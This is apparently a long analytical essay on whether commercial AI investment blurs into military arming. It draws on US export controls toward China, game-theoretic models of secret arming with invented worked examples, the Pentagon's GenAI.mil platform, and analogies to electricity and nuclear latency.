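| | Relations with China | Did US officials think they could tell? | Could China buy elsewhere? | US controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1950s to 1971** | Hostile | No | Increasingly, after allies relaxed their rules in 1958 | Embargo |
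| **1980s** | Friendly | They had no need to | Partly | Much looser |
| **1990s and 2000s** | Wary | Yes, mostly | Yes, from American allies | End-user control |
| **2022** | Hostile | No | Hardly, for the best chips | Country-wide control on advanced chips |

Kot concedes that hostility might explain both the controls and the doubt, because a government that fears a rival will want to restrict trade with it and will readily assume that the rival's companies serve its army. The best test would compare two periods when relations were equally hostile but officials differed in how well they thought they could tell commercial companies from military ones. Kot warns that such a pair may not exist. The thesis also covers only American policy towards China, so it cannot show that other governments behave the same way.

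Washington loosened its computer controls in 1996, even though relations with China were getting worse, especially during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96. If hostility alone set the policy, the controls should have tightened. But this doesn't show that Kot is right, because the "Run Faster" officials had another good reason to loosen them. China could buy similar computers elsewhere. In 2022 the United States and a few allies controlled the equipment for making the best chips, so a ban had a much better chance of working. Washington may have changed its policy partly because by then it could deny China something important.

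Economic rivalry is another possible cause. One analyst whom Kot quotes thought the 2022 rules were meant to "openly block China's path to become an advanced economic peer". Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the aim was to limit China's military capacity and that the United States was "not seeking a decoupling". Her statement is only modest evidence, since a government trying to hold back a competitor would also have reason to cite security. Kot points out that Western governments have put tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which have little direct military use, and that the United States and Japan had bitter disputes over technology in the 1980s even though they were allies. Some restrictions on Chinese AI would therefore be likely even if everyone could see which companies worked for the army.

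Trade bargaining seems to have affected when the Pentagon blacklisted Alibaba, Baidu, and BYD. UNN's *Pentagon proposes adding Alibaba, Baidu, and BYD to 1260H list* relays a Reuters report that the Pentagon told Congress in a letter dated October 7, 2025, that the three companies belonged on the list. Three weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce. *Pentagon Adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD to Chinese Military Groups Blacklist* (Fu, 2026) reports that the Pentagon published the names and withdrew them in February, then published them for good in June, about three weeks after Trump visited Beijing. Nobody has officially explained the delay, but the Pentagon had reached its view of the companies eight months before it acted, so doubts about them cannot explain the timing.

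Doubt about whether AI investment is commercial or military does not by itself lead governments to impose controls. Taiwan's chips are as useful to an army as any that China makes, but the United States does not expect to fight Taiwan and has no export rule that treats all Taiwanese buyers as suspect.

The sale of Nvidia's H200 chips is the hardest case for Kot's explanation. The H200 is far more powerful than the chips American firms could sell to China under the earlier controls. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licence applications for such chips case by case instead of refusing them by default. Buyers had to show that they had adequate security procedures and could not use the chips for military purposes.

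For these chips, Washington had gone back to a form of end-user control. Nothing suggests it had become any better at telling Chinese buyers apart. Five months later the Pentagon called Alibaba and Baidu military companies. Both are major AI developers and likely customers for a chip like the H200. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology instead of driving them to Huawei. The "Run Faster" officials had made much the same case about computers thirty years earlier.

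Doubt about who will use the chips probably affects how a government restricts trade more than whether it does. An official who wants to keep chips from a rival's army and trusts the checks on buyers can block sales to military buyers and allow the rest. Without that trust, the official has to either refuse everyone or accept that the army will get some of the chips. The US government chose to refuse in 2022 and accepted more of the risk in 2026. Money and diplomacy explain that change better than anything it had learned about China's companies.

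## Does commercial activity make hidden arming easier?

A government that sells chips to a rival's companies on the promise that no army will use them relies on few buyers wanting to break that promise. How tempted they are depends on what a state gains by arming in secret, what this costs, and how likely its rival is to notice. Two formal models of arming address these questions. Neither includes a commercial sector, but it is fairly easy to see where one would fit.

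### Why states keep each other guessing

Many theories of war assume that a state knows something its rival does not, usually its own strength. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) study how such secrets arise. In their models, two states start with no secrets, and each then buys military capacity without seeing what the other buys. The states bargain over a dispute, and if bargaining fails, they fight a war whose payoffs depend on both sides' purchases. Meirowitz and Sartori show, for a large class of such models, that each state has reason to keep the other unsure of its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

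When a state can buy arms in secret, it often has a reason to do something other than what its rival expects. If two states were certain to settle peacefully, each could secretly skip buying weapons it would never use and spend the money on something else. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019) use this reasoning in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* to show that hidden arms cannot keep the peace by deterrence. But if both states were known to be unarmed, each might be tempted to arm in secret and then fight or demand more.

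In the models, states therefore arm at random. Real governments do not literally do this, but Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues explain that the randomness can represent a rival's ignorance of exactly how the other side weighs its costs and benefits. In another of their interpretations, which suits AI well, a state invests in an uncertain military technology and the randomness represents whether it works. The rival could then see the whole investment and still not know how strong the state had become.

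*Investing in Failure*, an unfinished draft by Meirowitz and Ramsay, describes a small game that shows the effect. Two countries dispute a prize worth 1. Each can accept half, but if either refuses, they fight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that war gives each country 0.4 if neither is armed and 0.2 if both are, because stronger armies destroy more. If only one is armed, it gets 0.75 and the other gets 0.1. An unarmed country accepts half, while an armed one refuses, hoping its opponent is unarmed.

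If arming costs 0.26, no country arms. Even against an opponent that was certainly unarmed, an armed country would get 0.75 − 0.26 = 0.49, which is less than the 0.5 it could get without arming.

If the cost falls to 0.22, the same gamble gives 0.53 and becomes tempting. But if its opponent were certain to be armed, a country would do better not to arm. If the two countries behave alike, the only stable arrangement is for each to arm with a probability of one in five, which makes arming and not arming both worth 0.42 on average. They avoid war only when both are unarmed, so they fight 36% of the time, and both are worse off than when arming cost more.

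A commercial AI industry could cause such a fall in cost, because an army pays less for equipment it shares with paying customers. The game exaggerates the danger because it allows only one settlement, while real negotiators can propose others. Still, Meirowitz and Ramsay report that the 2008 paper found states can rule out war only under a strong condition.

Commercial activity also makes the models' main assumption more plausible. Meirowitz and Sartori assume that neither state sees the other arm, which would be implausible for an openly military site as large as Huawei's Horinger data centre. But if the site has commercial cover, a rival can see every building and still not know whether the state is arming. The rival need not be completely ignorant. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues say their own results hold if each side has some information about the other's strength, as long as some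 doubt remains.

### When a rival might strike first

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) models a state whose rival can attack before its new weapons are ready. The first state, the target, decides whether to invest in arms that would make it stronger in the next period. The rival, the deterrer, may or may not detect the investment. It then either attacks while the target is still weak or offers a settlement, which the target can accept or reject by fighting. If the target has invested and the deterrer does not attack, a power shift follows (a change in how the two would fare in a war), and the target can demand better terms.

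In an online appendix to the article, Debs and Monteiro state when arming is too expensive to bother with. This is the case if

δ[*w*(1) − *w*(0)] ≤ *k*,

where *w*(1) and *w*(0) are what the target would get from a war with and without the new arms, *k* is the cost of the investment, and δ reduces the benefit because it comes later.

Suppose arming is worth the cost and would shift power enough that the deterrer would fight to prevent it. If the deterrer can see everything, there is peace, because the target knows the deterrer would attack before the target could benefit, and so it does not invest.

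If the deterrer might miss the investment, the target may be tempted to present the power shift as a *fait accompli*. The deterrer knows this, so finding nothing does not fully reassure it. It may attack without conclusive evidence, and some of these attacks will hit a state that was not arming. Debs and Monteiro illustrate this with the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The two models differ on why a state would keep its arming secret, and commercial cover could serve either purpose. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state hides its arming to avoid an attack while it is weak. In Meirowitz and Sartori's model, nobody can attack early, but a state still prefers to keep its rival uncertain about its arming because the two will bargain later.

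### Diverting commercial capacity: a worked example

The following example comes from neither paper, and its numbers are invented. A state is considering a hidden programme. Its rival detects the programme with probability *q*. The state gains *G* if it escapes detection and loses *L* if the rival catches it, and it pays the cost *c* either way. So

net gain = (1 − *q*)*G* − *c* − *qL*.

Suppose a state gains *G* = 12 if it arms without being noticed and loses *L* = 20 if its rival notices. A dedicated military programme needs its own sites and suppliers, so suppose it costs 10 and the rival has a 70% chance of noticing it. The expected net gain is 0.3 × 12 − 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −20.4, so the state would be better off not trying.

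Suppose the state instead diverts chips and engineers from its commercial AI industry. Customers have already paid for much of the expense, so the cost is 5, and the rival has only a 10% chance of noticing. The net gain is +3.8.

| | Chance of detection (*q*) | Cost (*c*) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dedicated programme** | 70% | 10 | −20.4 |
| **Cheaper equipment, but no cover** | 70% | 5 | −15.4 |
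| **Commercial cover, but no saving** | 10% | 10 | −1.2 |
| **Diverted commercial capacity** | 10% | 5 | +3.8 |
| **Diverted capacity that is expensive to convert** | 10% | 9 | −0.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from the lower chance of detection, but neither advantage is enough on its own. The result is also fragile. If converting the commercial equipment for military use raises the cost from 5 to 9, as in the last row, diversion is no longer worthwhile, however well hidden the first purchase was.

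Diversion is worthwhile on average whenever *q*, the rival's chance of noticing it, is below (*G* − *c*)/(*G* + *L*). This limit is about 22% at a cost of 5 and about 9% at a cost of 9. A rival that could raise its chance of noticing from 10% to 25% would therefore make diversion a net loss on average even at the lower cost, while still missing three programmes out of four.

Delay also weakens the incentive to divert, because a capability that arrives late is worth less. With the 10% chance of detection and the cost of 5, diversion is no longer worthwhile once delay reduces *G* from 12 to below about 7.8.

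When diversion is worthwhile, a state that doesn't intend to arm is also in danger. Suppose a preventive attack does the same damage, *L*, whether or not the state was arming. To remove the incentive to divert, the rival would have to attack about 43% of the time after finding nothing.

The rival would attack without evidence only if it thought hidden arming was likely enough. Suppose a war would do it 6 units of harm, and a successful hidden programme would do it 30. It would then be willing to attack once it believed there was a 20% chance of a programme. If states armed more often than that, the rival would always attack and they would stop arming, but if they armed less often, it would never attack and they would be tempted to arm again. So its belief settles at 20%, and four out of five attacks made without evidence hit a state that was not arming.

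If war cost the rival only 3, it would attack once it saw a 10% chance that the state was arming, and nine out of ten such attacks would mistakenly hit a state that was not. Debs and Monteiro reach the same odd conclusion in their model, where more effective preventive wars are more likely to be fought against states that are not arming.

### Why the United States and China have less to hide

This sort of attack is hard to imagine between the United States and China, because both have nuclear weapons and bombing the other's data centres would risk far more than it could save. If a rival can neither stop an arming programme nor punish it, the arming state gets the benefit of 12 whether or not anyone notices. An open, dedicated programme would then be worth 12 − 10 = 2, and one that shared commercial equipment would be worth 7. Sharing equipment would still save money, but hiding the programme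 would add no further benefit.

Both countries seem to behave roughly this way. The Chinese military publishes thousands of AI contracts, and the Pentagon announces new AI tools in press releases. Each presumably hides some programmes, and a Chinese company caught helping the army can lose access to American chips. Even so, cover is most valuable to a weaker state whose enemies would accept the losses involved in attacking it.

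A rival that fears hidden arming can also keep more weapons of its own. In the draft paper *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon, 2011), two states decide in each period whether to build another unit of arms and then whether to attack. They can see each other's stocks, but they choose at the same time, so either can get one unit ahead before the other responds. In the simplest version, an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least *m* times as many arms as the defender. If neither side starts with an advantage, both build until getting one unit ahead would no longer be enough to win.

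If a successful attack requires an arms ratio of *m* = 1.5, the two states stop at three units each. At two units each, one more would give a ratio of 3 to 2, which is just enough, but at three each it would give only 4 to 3. If we extend Fearon's arithmetic so that a state could add three units by converting commercial capacity before its rival reacted, six units each would not be enough for safety, because the ratio would be 9 to 6. The two would be safe only at seven each, where it would be 10 to 7. Fearon likewise finds, in a richer version of the game, that the stable level of arms is higher when states are worse at monitoring a sudden build-up.

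If a state could quickly convert commercial AI to military use, its rival may arm more even if the conversion never happens. Both sides would then pay for larger stocks of weapons, which is a more plausible danger for two nuclear powers than a preventive war.

### How quickly can an army use a commercial model?

For office work, conversion can take less than a year. The best-documented recent case is GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that gives staff access to commercial AI models. It launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. By the end of August 2026, more than 1.7 million of over 3 million military and civilian personnel had used it. That figure counts anyone who has tried the platform, so it shows that access spread quickly but is little evidence of how well people use it.

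ChatGPT took longer to reach GenAI.mil. The Pentagon added a version called ChatGPT Mil on August 31, 2026, along with a version of Grok. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* dates the Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI to 2025, at least eight months before the launch. In mid-June, OpenAI still expected to launch in "early July", as Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*. The model arrived almost two months after that, for reasons that are unclear.

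Security testing takes up some of the time needed to prepare a model for GenAI.mil. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) cites a former defence official who said the required testing involves the Defense Information Systems Agency and the National Security Agency. The model must meet a Pentagon security standard for sensitive but unclassified information. The Navy's guidance also forbids its staff to enter health information or personally identifying details.

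Once people have access, the platform may save them a lot of time. The Pentagon told Congress in May that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used it to write a complete operations order for an exercise. It said nine writers finished in six weeks a job that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. The Pentagon was describing its own product, and speed does not show that the order was any good. But if the claim is roughly right, an ordinary commercial model can make a headquarters work faster without any change to its weapons.

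However, GenAI.mil is a poor guide to what a combat system costs. Military Times reports that Pentagon and OpenAI officials do not intend to use its models for combat, and that the Pentagon is developing separate AI tools for classified networks. Those tools involve expenses that an office chatbot mostly does not.

An army that wants a model to recognise enemy launchers has to collect pictures of them and pay people with the right security clearances to do the labelling. It may not be able to share the pictures with the company that made the model. OpenAI says that data on GenAI.mil stays inside the government's systems and does not train its public or commercial models. This protects secrets, but it also means that military use does not improve the company's ordinary products, so the army has to pay for any special training itself.

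A model on a classified network needs chips in a secure building and staff with clearances. An army can use a commercial data centre for some of this work, but it saves less if it has to isolate or move the machines.

Connecting an AI model to radars, radios and launchers is slow because much of that equipment is old and was never designed for it. The army then has to test whether the whole system works when an enemy is jamming its signals or trying to fool its cameras, and a retailer's test results don't help with that.

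A staff officer can learn to draft documents with a chatbot in an afternoon, but a battery commander who has to decide in seconds whether to trust a computer's choice of target needs much more training, and so does everyone else in the chain of command.

The US military has put a commercial AI model to use in a war quite quickly. Anthropic signed its Pentagon contract in July 2025, and by March 2026 its model Claude was reportedly supporting the bombing of Iran. The military may have begun the work before the contract, so the process may have taken longer than eight months. The reported support could also mean anything from summarising reports to suggesting targets.

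There is less evidence about China. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. In October, Reuters reported that the state-owned weapons maker Norinco had unveiled a military vehicle powered by DeepSeek's technology as early as February, and that about a dozen military tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek. So Chinese suppliers and buyers took an interest almost at once. But a company can unveil a vehicle long before any unit can use it, and a tender is only a request, so this evidence doesn't show whether Chinese forces convert commercial models to military use faster than American forces do.

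In the worked example, office and planning software probably belongs near the cost of 5, and a targeting system near 9 or above. Nobody has measured these costs well enough to be sure. Chips used by an army also can't earn money from customers, so when computing power is scarce, diverting a large amount of it is expensive even if the army pays nothing.

### Secrecy makes conversion harder

A state that wants to hide a conversion cannot do everything the Pentagon did with GenAI.mil. It has to restrict who knows about the system, so fewer engineers and users can find its faults. It may also avoid outdoor trials that a satellite could photograph, but then it does not know whether the system works.

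Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026) show in *Learning When to Fight* that this changes the bargaining. In their model, one state makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to another. The receiving state does not know its own strength at first, but it can pay to find out in secret, for example by testing a weapon. The offering state does not know whether the test took place or what it showed.

If testing is very expensive, nobody tests, both sides are equally ignorant, and they settle. If testing is cheap, the state receiving the offer always tests, and it fights if it finds that it is too strong to accept the offer. War is most likely when the cost of testing is moderate, because the state making the offer has to guess whether its rival has tested. It sometimes makes a low offer in case its rival has tested and found that it is weak. A rival that has not tested would reject that offer and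 fight.

Testing a converted AI model could well fall into this middle range. An army can run simulations indoors for little money, but a realistic trial with aircraft and jamming is expensive and might reveal the programme. Even a rival that correctly guesses a state is converting a commercial model may not know whether the state has any confidence in the result.

Better cover may also have mixed effects in the model. If it makes testing easier, a weak state might learn that it is weak and accept a modest offer it would otherwise have rejected. Gibilisco and colleagues find that this can happen when uncertainty is high and mostly about the state's own costs of fighting. When the uncertainty is about which side would win, which is closer to the case of a new targeting system, more uncertainty leads to more war.

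### How commercial cover fails

Commercial cover hides military work among ordinary business, but it also puts that work near many people who are not used to keeping secrets. At a cloud company, any of the engineers, sales staff, suppliers or auditors might notice that a large customer is unidentified.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each person who knows about a programme has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it. If 100 people know, the chance of exposure is about 10%, as in the worked example. If 250 know, it is about 22%, which is just enough to make the diversion a loss. A conversion that needs labelled data, secure networks and trained crews could easily involve more than 250 people.

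Employees have exposed military work before. In 2018 thousands of Google's staff signed a letter objecting to Project Maven, under which the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage. The protest made the project famous, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Employees can object publicly to military work at much less risk in a country with a free press than in China.

The Soviet organisation Biopreparat maintained its cover for more than 15 years with tens of thousands of employees. If each employee had known the secret and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it, the cover would almost certainly have failed. Either most of them did not know what the work was for, or the penalties for talking were severe enough to silence them. A large workforce is therefore a much better safeguard against hidden arming in some countries than in others.

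Companies also disclose military work deliberately. A young firm with a defence contract has an incentive to tell investors about it, because the contract makes the firm look reliable. OpenAI told reporters more than two months in advance that ChatGPT would be available on GenAI.mil. Listed companies have to report large customers and shareholders. Researchers also want to publish their work, which is how outsiders learned of Chang Guang's model for spotting warships.

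Armies that want many companies to compete for contracts have to tell those companies what they need. Chinese military units do this in public notices, and American researchers have learned a great deal from them. A government that realises foreign researchers are reading its tenders can stop publishing them, but it would then hear from fewer suppliers and probably pay more. The contracts it most wants to hide are likely to be unpublished already, so researchers can learn more about ordinary purchases than about secret programmes from the published ones.

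Finally, a firm may refuse. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon made public which uses of Claude the company would not permit and that the military wanted the restrictions removed. A state that approaches several companies about a secret programme has to reveal something to each of them, including those that turn it down. It can avoid this by using only companies it controls, but foreign analysts already suspect those companies, so using them provides the least cover.

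## Does the blurring undermine the arming model?

A state that hides military work inside its companies has still decided to arm. It pays for the work and stands to lose something if a rival finds out. The opposing view is that commercial AI investment involves no decision to arm, so a model of arming cannot describe it. The arming model assumes that arming is a pure cost, that a government chooses it, that a rival might not see it, and that strength comes from the arms a state has built up, and commercial AI fits none of these assumptions neatly.

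### "Arming is a pure cost"

A government buys a tank only if it expects a military benefit, because a tank earns nothing, while a data centre can earn money. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, points out that a country with a lead in AI has reason to protect that lead even without a defence motive, because AI has other benefits for the country.

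Commercial profit is awkward for Debs and Monteiro's model because the model relies on cost to hold states back. If an investment makes a profit, its cost in the model is negative, and the state invests even when the military gain is tiny. To deter it, a rival would have to threaten enough harm to outweigh the commercial profit as well as the military gain.

The best defence of the model separates building capacity from converting it to military use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data centre costs 10 to build, customers will pay 12 for its services, and adapting it for the army costs another 4. A company would build it for the profit of 2, even with no military use in mind. The government would then spend the 4 if the military capability were worth 4.5 to it, though it would not have paid 14 for a dedicated military centre. Arming still has a cost, so the model still applies, but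 only to the decision to convert the centre.

The reply gets weaker as the cost of conversion falls. If conversion cost 0.1 instead of 4, the government would have almost nothing left to decide, and a rival could reasonably count the whole AI industry as military strength. The cost may be nearly that low for office software, but it is not for targeting systems.

The objection also depends on AI investment being profitable, which is uncertain while the largest companies are spending about as much as they earn from operations. But if the investment fails, shareholders bear most of the loss, and the army can still use the machines.

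### "A government decides"

Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, observe that a commercial firm's efforts to innovate depend mainly on business opportunities, not on rivalry between states. The firm's interests may conflict with its government's, since a rival state is a potential customer. If AI spending rises because people like chatbots, the defence ministry didn't choose the increase, and a rival can learn little from it about the government's plans.

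However, governments subsidise companies, license their sales and buy their products. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, partly with money it had set aside for making secure military chips. It also decides which chips Nvidia can sell to China, and Pentagon contracts give AI companies a reason to build what the military wants.

Johansen and Kruck describe four ways in which a government can steer private innovators. It can pool resources with them, rely on voluntary guidelines and loose contracts, build enough expertise to do without them, or impose binding rules with penalties. They find that American policy on autonomous weapons has moved through all four, in that order. They expect the changes to continue because every arrangement has a drawback. Firms innovate less under tight control, but if control is loose they may neglect what the military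 needs or let the technology reach a rival.

So the government still makes a decision, but it is more about how hard to steer its companies than about how much they build. This makes it harder for a peaceful government to reassure a rival. It can promise that its companies will not help the army only if it controls them firmly, and Kot lists such control among the signs that make foreigners suspicious.

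### "A rival may not see it"

A secret programme on the scale of commercial AI would be almost impossible. Pruet and colleagues report that private investment in American AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024, and that the largest cloud companies, whose accounts are public, were spending several times as much on AI computing in 2025. The Pentagon's whole research, development and testing budget that year was about $140 billion.

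But the accounts do not show how much of the computing an army uses. To deter arming in the way Debs and Monteiro describe, a rival has to see the decision to militarise, not just the spending.

The public figures do give the rival an upper limit on the army's computing power. If the rival can see 100 units, the army may be using anywhere from none to all 100. Whether the rival should worry about the army's present share or the whole 100 depends on how quickly the army could take over the rest.

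### "Power comes from a stock of arms"

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, raise a problem beyond who pays for AI or who can see the investment. They think AI is a general-purpose technology, like the steam engine, electricity or the computer. Economists use this term for a technology that keeps improving, has many uses across many industries, and becomes much more valuable once people redesign other things around it. Factories that simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came later, when they rearranged production so that each machine had its own motor.

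Ding and Dafoe argue that a general-purpose technology such as electricity strengthens an army through many small improvements and through the productivity of the whole economy. Nobody can see in advance which uses will matter. In the late 19th century, commentators expected electric rays that would destroy whole armies. Instead, electricity gave navies searchlights, radio and a way for one officer to fire several guns at once. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer with more than 130 inventions, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

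The gains also took decades. The first industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but they did not have their full effect on American manufacturing until the 1920s. The US Navy took about 15 years to fully adopt radio because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

Ding and Dafoe conclude that a general-purpose technology favours armies that can draw on a strong civilian industry. They compare Britain with Russia before and during the First World War. The Russian army had sponsored electrical research, trained scientists and produced good electric mines, but Russia's electrical industry was small and bought critical parts abroad. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. The Germans, who captured 100,000 men in the battle, could follow that army's plans because the Russians lacked the skills to encrypt their messages.

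To check whether Russia was simply bad at new technology, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which had few uses outside war. Russia did much better with submarines and had 18 diesel-electric ones before the war began. This comparison helps, but it involves only two countries, and the submarines depended partly on German engines.

If Ding and Dafoe are right, counting a rival's weapons is the wrong way to judge its military potential. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914, but by the end of the war its factories were making 30,000 a year.

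Yet the history of electricity can also be used to defend the arming model, because civilian industry did not strengthen armies automatically. Somebody had to train military electricians, refit ships and overrule admirals, which took money and deliberate effort. One could therefore treat military strength as the size of the civilian industry multiplied by the share of it that the army has learned to use. An industry of 100 with a share of 10% gives the same strength as an industry of 50 with a share of 20%. A rival can see the industry, but the army can spend money to raise its share partly without the rival seeing, much as the arming model describes.

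The timing is harder to judge. Ding and Dafoe calculate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, starting from the advances of the early 2010s, its largest military effects may not come until around the 2050s, though they allow that adoption may have become faster since electricity. The Pentagon's AI platform reached more than half of its staff within nine months, much faster than radio spread, but an army can give everyone a chatbot without reorganising anything. Early successes do not contradict the theory either. Russia was the first country to jam an enemy's radio in battle, in 1904, ten years before its defeat at Tannenberg. The theory will therefore be difficult to test for another few decades.

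### Is it an arms race?

Ding and Dafoe cite the growing talk of an "AI arms race" as an example of people treating AI like a single weapon. People who think this way look for killer robots and AI-guided hypersonic missiles, and may miss improvements in logistics, intelligence and manufacturing, which Ding and Dafoe expect to matter more.

The term "arms race" also suggests that each side builds because the other does. In Jervis's account, spending fades if the rival stops provoking it. American companies would probably keep building most of their data centres even if China closed all of its own, because their customers would still want the computing power. The term suits the Pentagon's proposed "sovereign AI arsenal" and the Chinese military's contracts far better than it suits the industry as a whole.

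*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains conflicting views on the dangers of such a race. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do a wide range of tasks at least as well as a person. Kreps thinks talk of an AI arms race is "steeped in fear and alarmism". In her view, the main risk is a long period in which states cannot tell how capable their rivals' AI is, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety. The editors note that the contributors define a race differently, and that another article counts five separate races between the United States and China.

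Some people accept the comparison with weapons because they expect advanced AI to bring a decisive military lead. Pruet and colleagues say this depends on whether AI's abilities improve gradually as a country spends more, or jump at some point. If they improve gradually, a country that is behind has little reason to attack, because it can tolerate the gap. If a small lead could suddenly become overwhelming, the country that is behind might prefer to attack first.

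For example, they imagine that from 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster. By 2040, navies would have made a century's worth of progress, and submarines that carry nuclear missiles might no longer be safe from attack. They also imagine a computer that can plan several moves further ahead than an opponent's. It might gain little until it could plan just beyond the opponent's limit, and then it could set traps the opponent would not recognise.

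These are illustrations, and Pruet and colleagues avoid predicting when either might happen. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in governments believing that access to the best AI is vital to national power.

Fearon, in the Kreps and colleagues collection, doubts that AGI could overturn nuclear deterrence. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy or stop nearly every weapon on the first attempt, without a real-world test of the plan. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or deliver them in other ways. So even a country with an enormous economic lead could not safely invade a nuclear power. Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a government might attack to prevent a disarming strike even if no such strike was possible.

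Fearon's argument is persuasive for the United States and China. It offers little reassurance to countries without nuclear weapons, because a rival with much better AI could defeat them without needing a disarming strike.

### Between economic growth and militarisation

A power shift can come from economic growth or from a deliberate military investment. Many theorists thought fast growth could cause a war, because a declining state might attack before its rival overtook it. Debs and Monteiro reply that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investments, and in *An Economic Theory of War* they call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare" (Monteiro and Debs 2018).

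If one country's economy grows by 3% a year and another's by 2%, the faster one gains only about 10% on the other in ten years, whereas a country that builds its first nuclear weapon can change the balance of power in a day.

AI investment resembles both economic growth and militarisation. Companies build most of the capacity for commercial reasons, so it grows the way an economy does. But an army has to decide to convert that capacity to military use, and then do it. For combat systems, most of the sudden change would come from this conversion, so they are closer to militarisation. AI's effects on factories and research are closer to ordinary growth, and on Ding and Dafoe's timetable a rival would have decades to respond.

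An abrupt advance in AI would not fit either description. A company trying to sell a better research tool might produce a large and rapid power shift without any government deciding to arm. Pruet and colleagues cite an economic model in which AI doubles the world's productivity in three years, if AGI needs no more than 2,500 times the computation used to train the largest models so far. If one country got most of that growth first, its rival might face an economic shift as fast as any military one. No major power has ever grown at close to that rate, so the rarity of such shifts in the past is weak evidence of what would happen.

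### Comparing conversion with a three-month crisis

Which view of commercial AI is right may depend on how long conversion takes. The following comparison is an inference with invented numbers, and does not come from any of the works discussed here.

Suppose two states quarrel for three months and then either settle or fight. A state that starts converting its commercial AI to military use on the first day will finish in time only if conversion takes three months or less. If conversion takes longer, say *T* months, the state needs a secret head start of *T* − 3 months.

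Suppose also that a rival has a 5% chance each month of noticing the work if it has commercial cover, and a 20% chance if it takes place at an openly military site. If *p* is the monthly chance, the state keeps its secret throughout the head start with a probability of

(1 − *p*)^(*T* − 3).

| Conversion time | Head start needed | Chance of hiding it with commercial cover | Chance of hiding it without |
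|---|---|---|---|
| **Two weeks** | None | – | – |
| **One year** | 9 months | 63% | 13% |
| **Five years** | 57 months | 5% | Almost none |

If converting commercial AI to military use takes two weeks, both states can convert everything they have after the crisis begins. The military balance then depends on the stock of chips and models each already owns, most of it visible and bought for business. A state that secretly started converting early would gain two weeks at most. In this case, the critics of the arming model are largely right, because commercial decisions that nobody meant as arming determine the balance.

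If conversion takes a year, nothing a state starts during the crisis will be ready in time. A state with a nine-month head start has the new capability and its rival does not, however many chips the rival owns. Commercial cover makes the most difference in this case, raising the chance of keeping the secret from 13% to 63%.

If conversion takes five years, many of the chips the state starts with will be out of date before it finishes. The conversion needs its own budget, staff and replacement equipment for years, which amounts to a separate military programme even if it shares a building with a cloud company. The ordinary arming model describes this well. Commercial cover still helps the state hide the programme, but the rival has almost five years to notice it.

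Pruet and colleagues propose a related measure, "Compute Mobilization Latency", which is the time between a government's decision to use a country's computing power for a national purpose and the moment the machines are available. The measure would be useful, but it leaves out military data, trials and training, which probably take longer.

### What nuclear latency suggests

Nuclear technology offers a rough test, because several countries have had the means to make a bomb without having one. Political scientists call this nuclear latency, a form of latent capability.

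Iraq tried to convert civilian material during a crisis. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to build a bomb from the uranium fuel of its research reactors, which international inspectors already knew about. The plan needed roughly six months or more, but American-led bombing began in January 1991, before Iraq had succeeded. As the comparison would predict, Iraq's visible stock of fuel did not help it, because it could not convert the fuel in time.

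By mid-2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to international inspectors. American officials had estimated that Iran could produce enough bomb-grade uranium for one weapon in a week or two. US intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a bomb. Israel attacked in June anyway, and the United States joined in. This also fits, since the visible stock seems to have mattered more than doubts about its purpose. But Israel also claimed that Iran was secretly working on the other parts of a weapon, and Iran would have needed months or longer to make a usable weapon.

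Israel's history complicates the comparison. Shortly before the war of June 1967, it reportedly assembled one or more crude nuclear devices within weeks. It could do this only because it had spent about a decade on a nuclear programme at Dimona, which it described as peaceful. Conversion time therefore depends on whether one counts from the start of the programme or the start of assembly.

Conversion time helps predict which civilian assets a rival will count as military, but not how frightened the rival will be. Japan has tonnes of separated plutonium from its civilian programme and the skills to use it, and estimates of how long it would need to build a bomb range from several months to several years. No rival has bombed its plants. Japan accepts inspections and is allied with the United States, so its neighbours have less reason to fear the stock and would risk more by attacking it.

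In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), Volpe argues that a state can use nuclear latency to win concessions without building a bomb. It has to be close enough to a bomb for others to believe it might build one, but not so close that they doubt its promise to stop. A country with a large AI industry would find the promise harder to make, because closing its data centres would harm its own businesses, whereas a country can close an enrichment plant and still have electricity.

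### What would break the comparison

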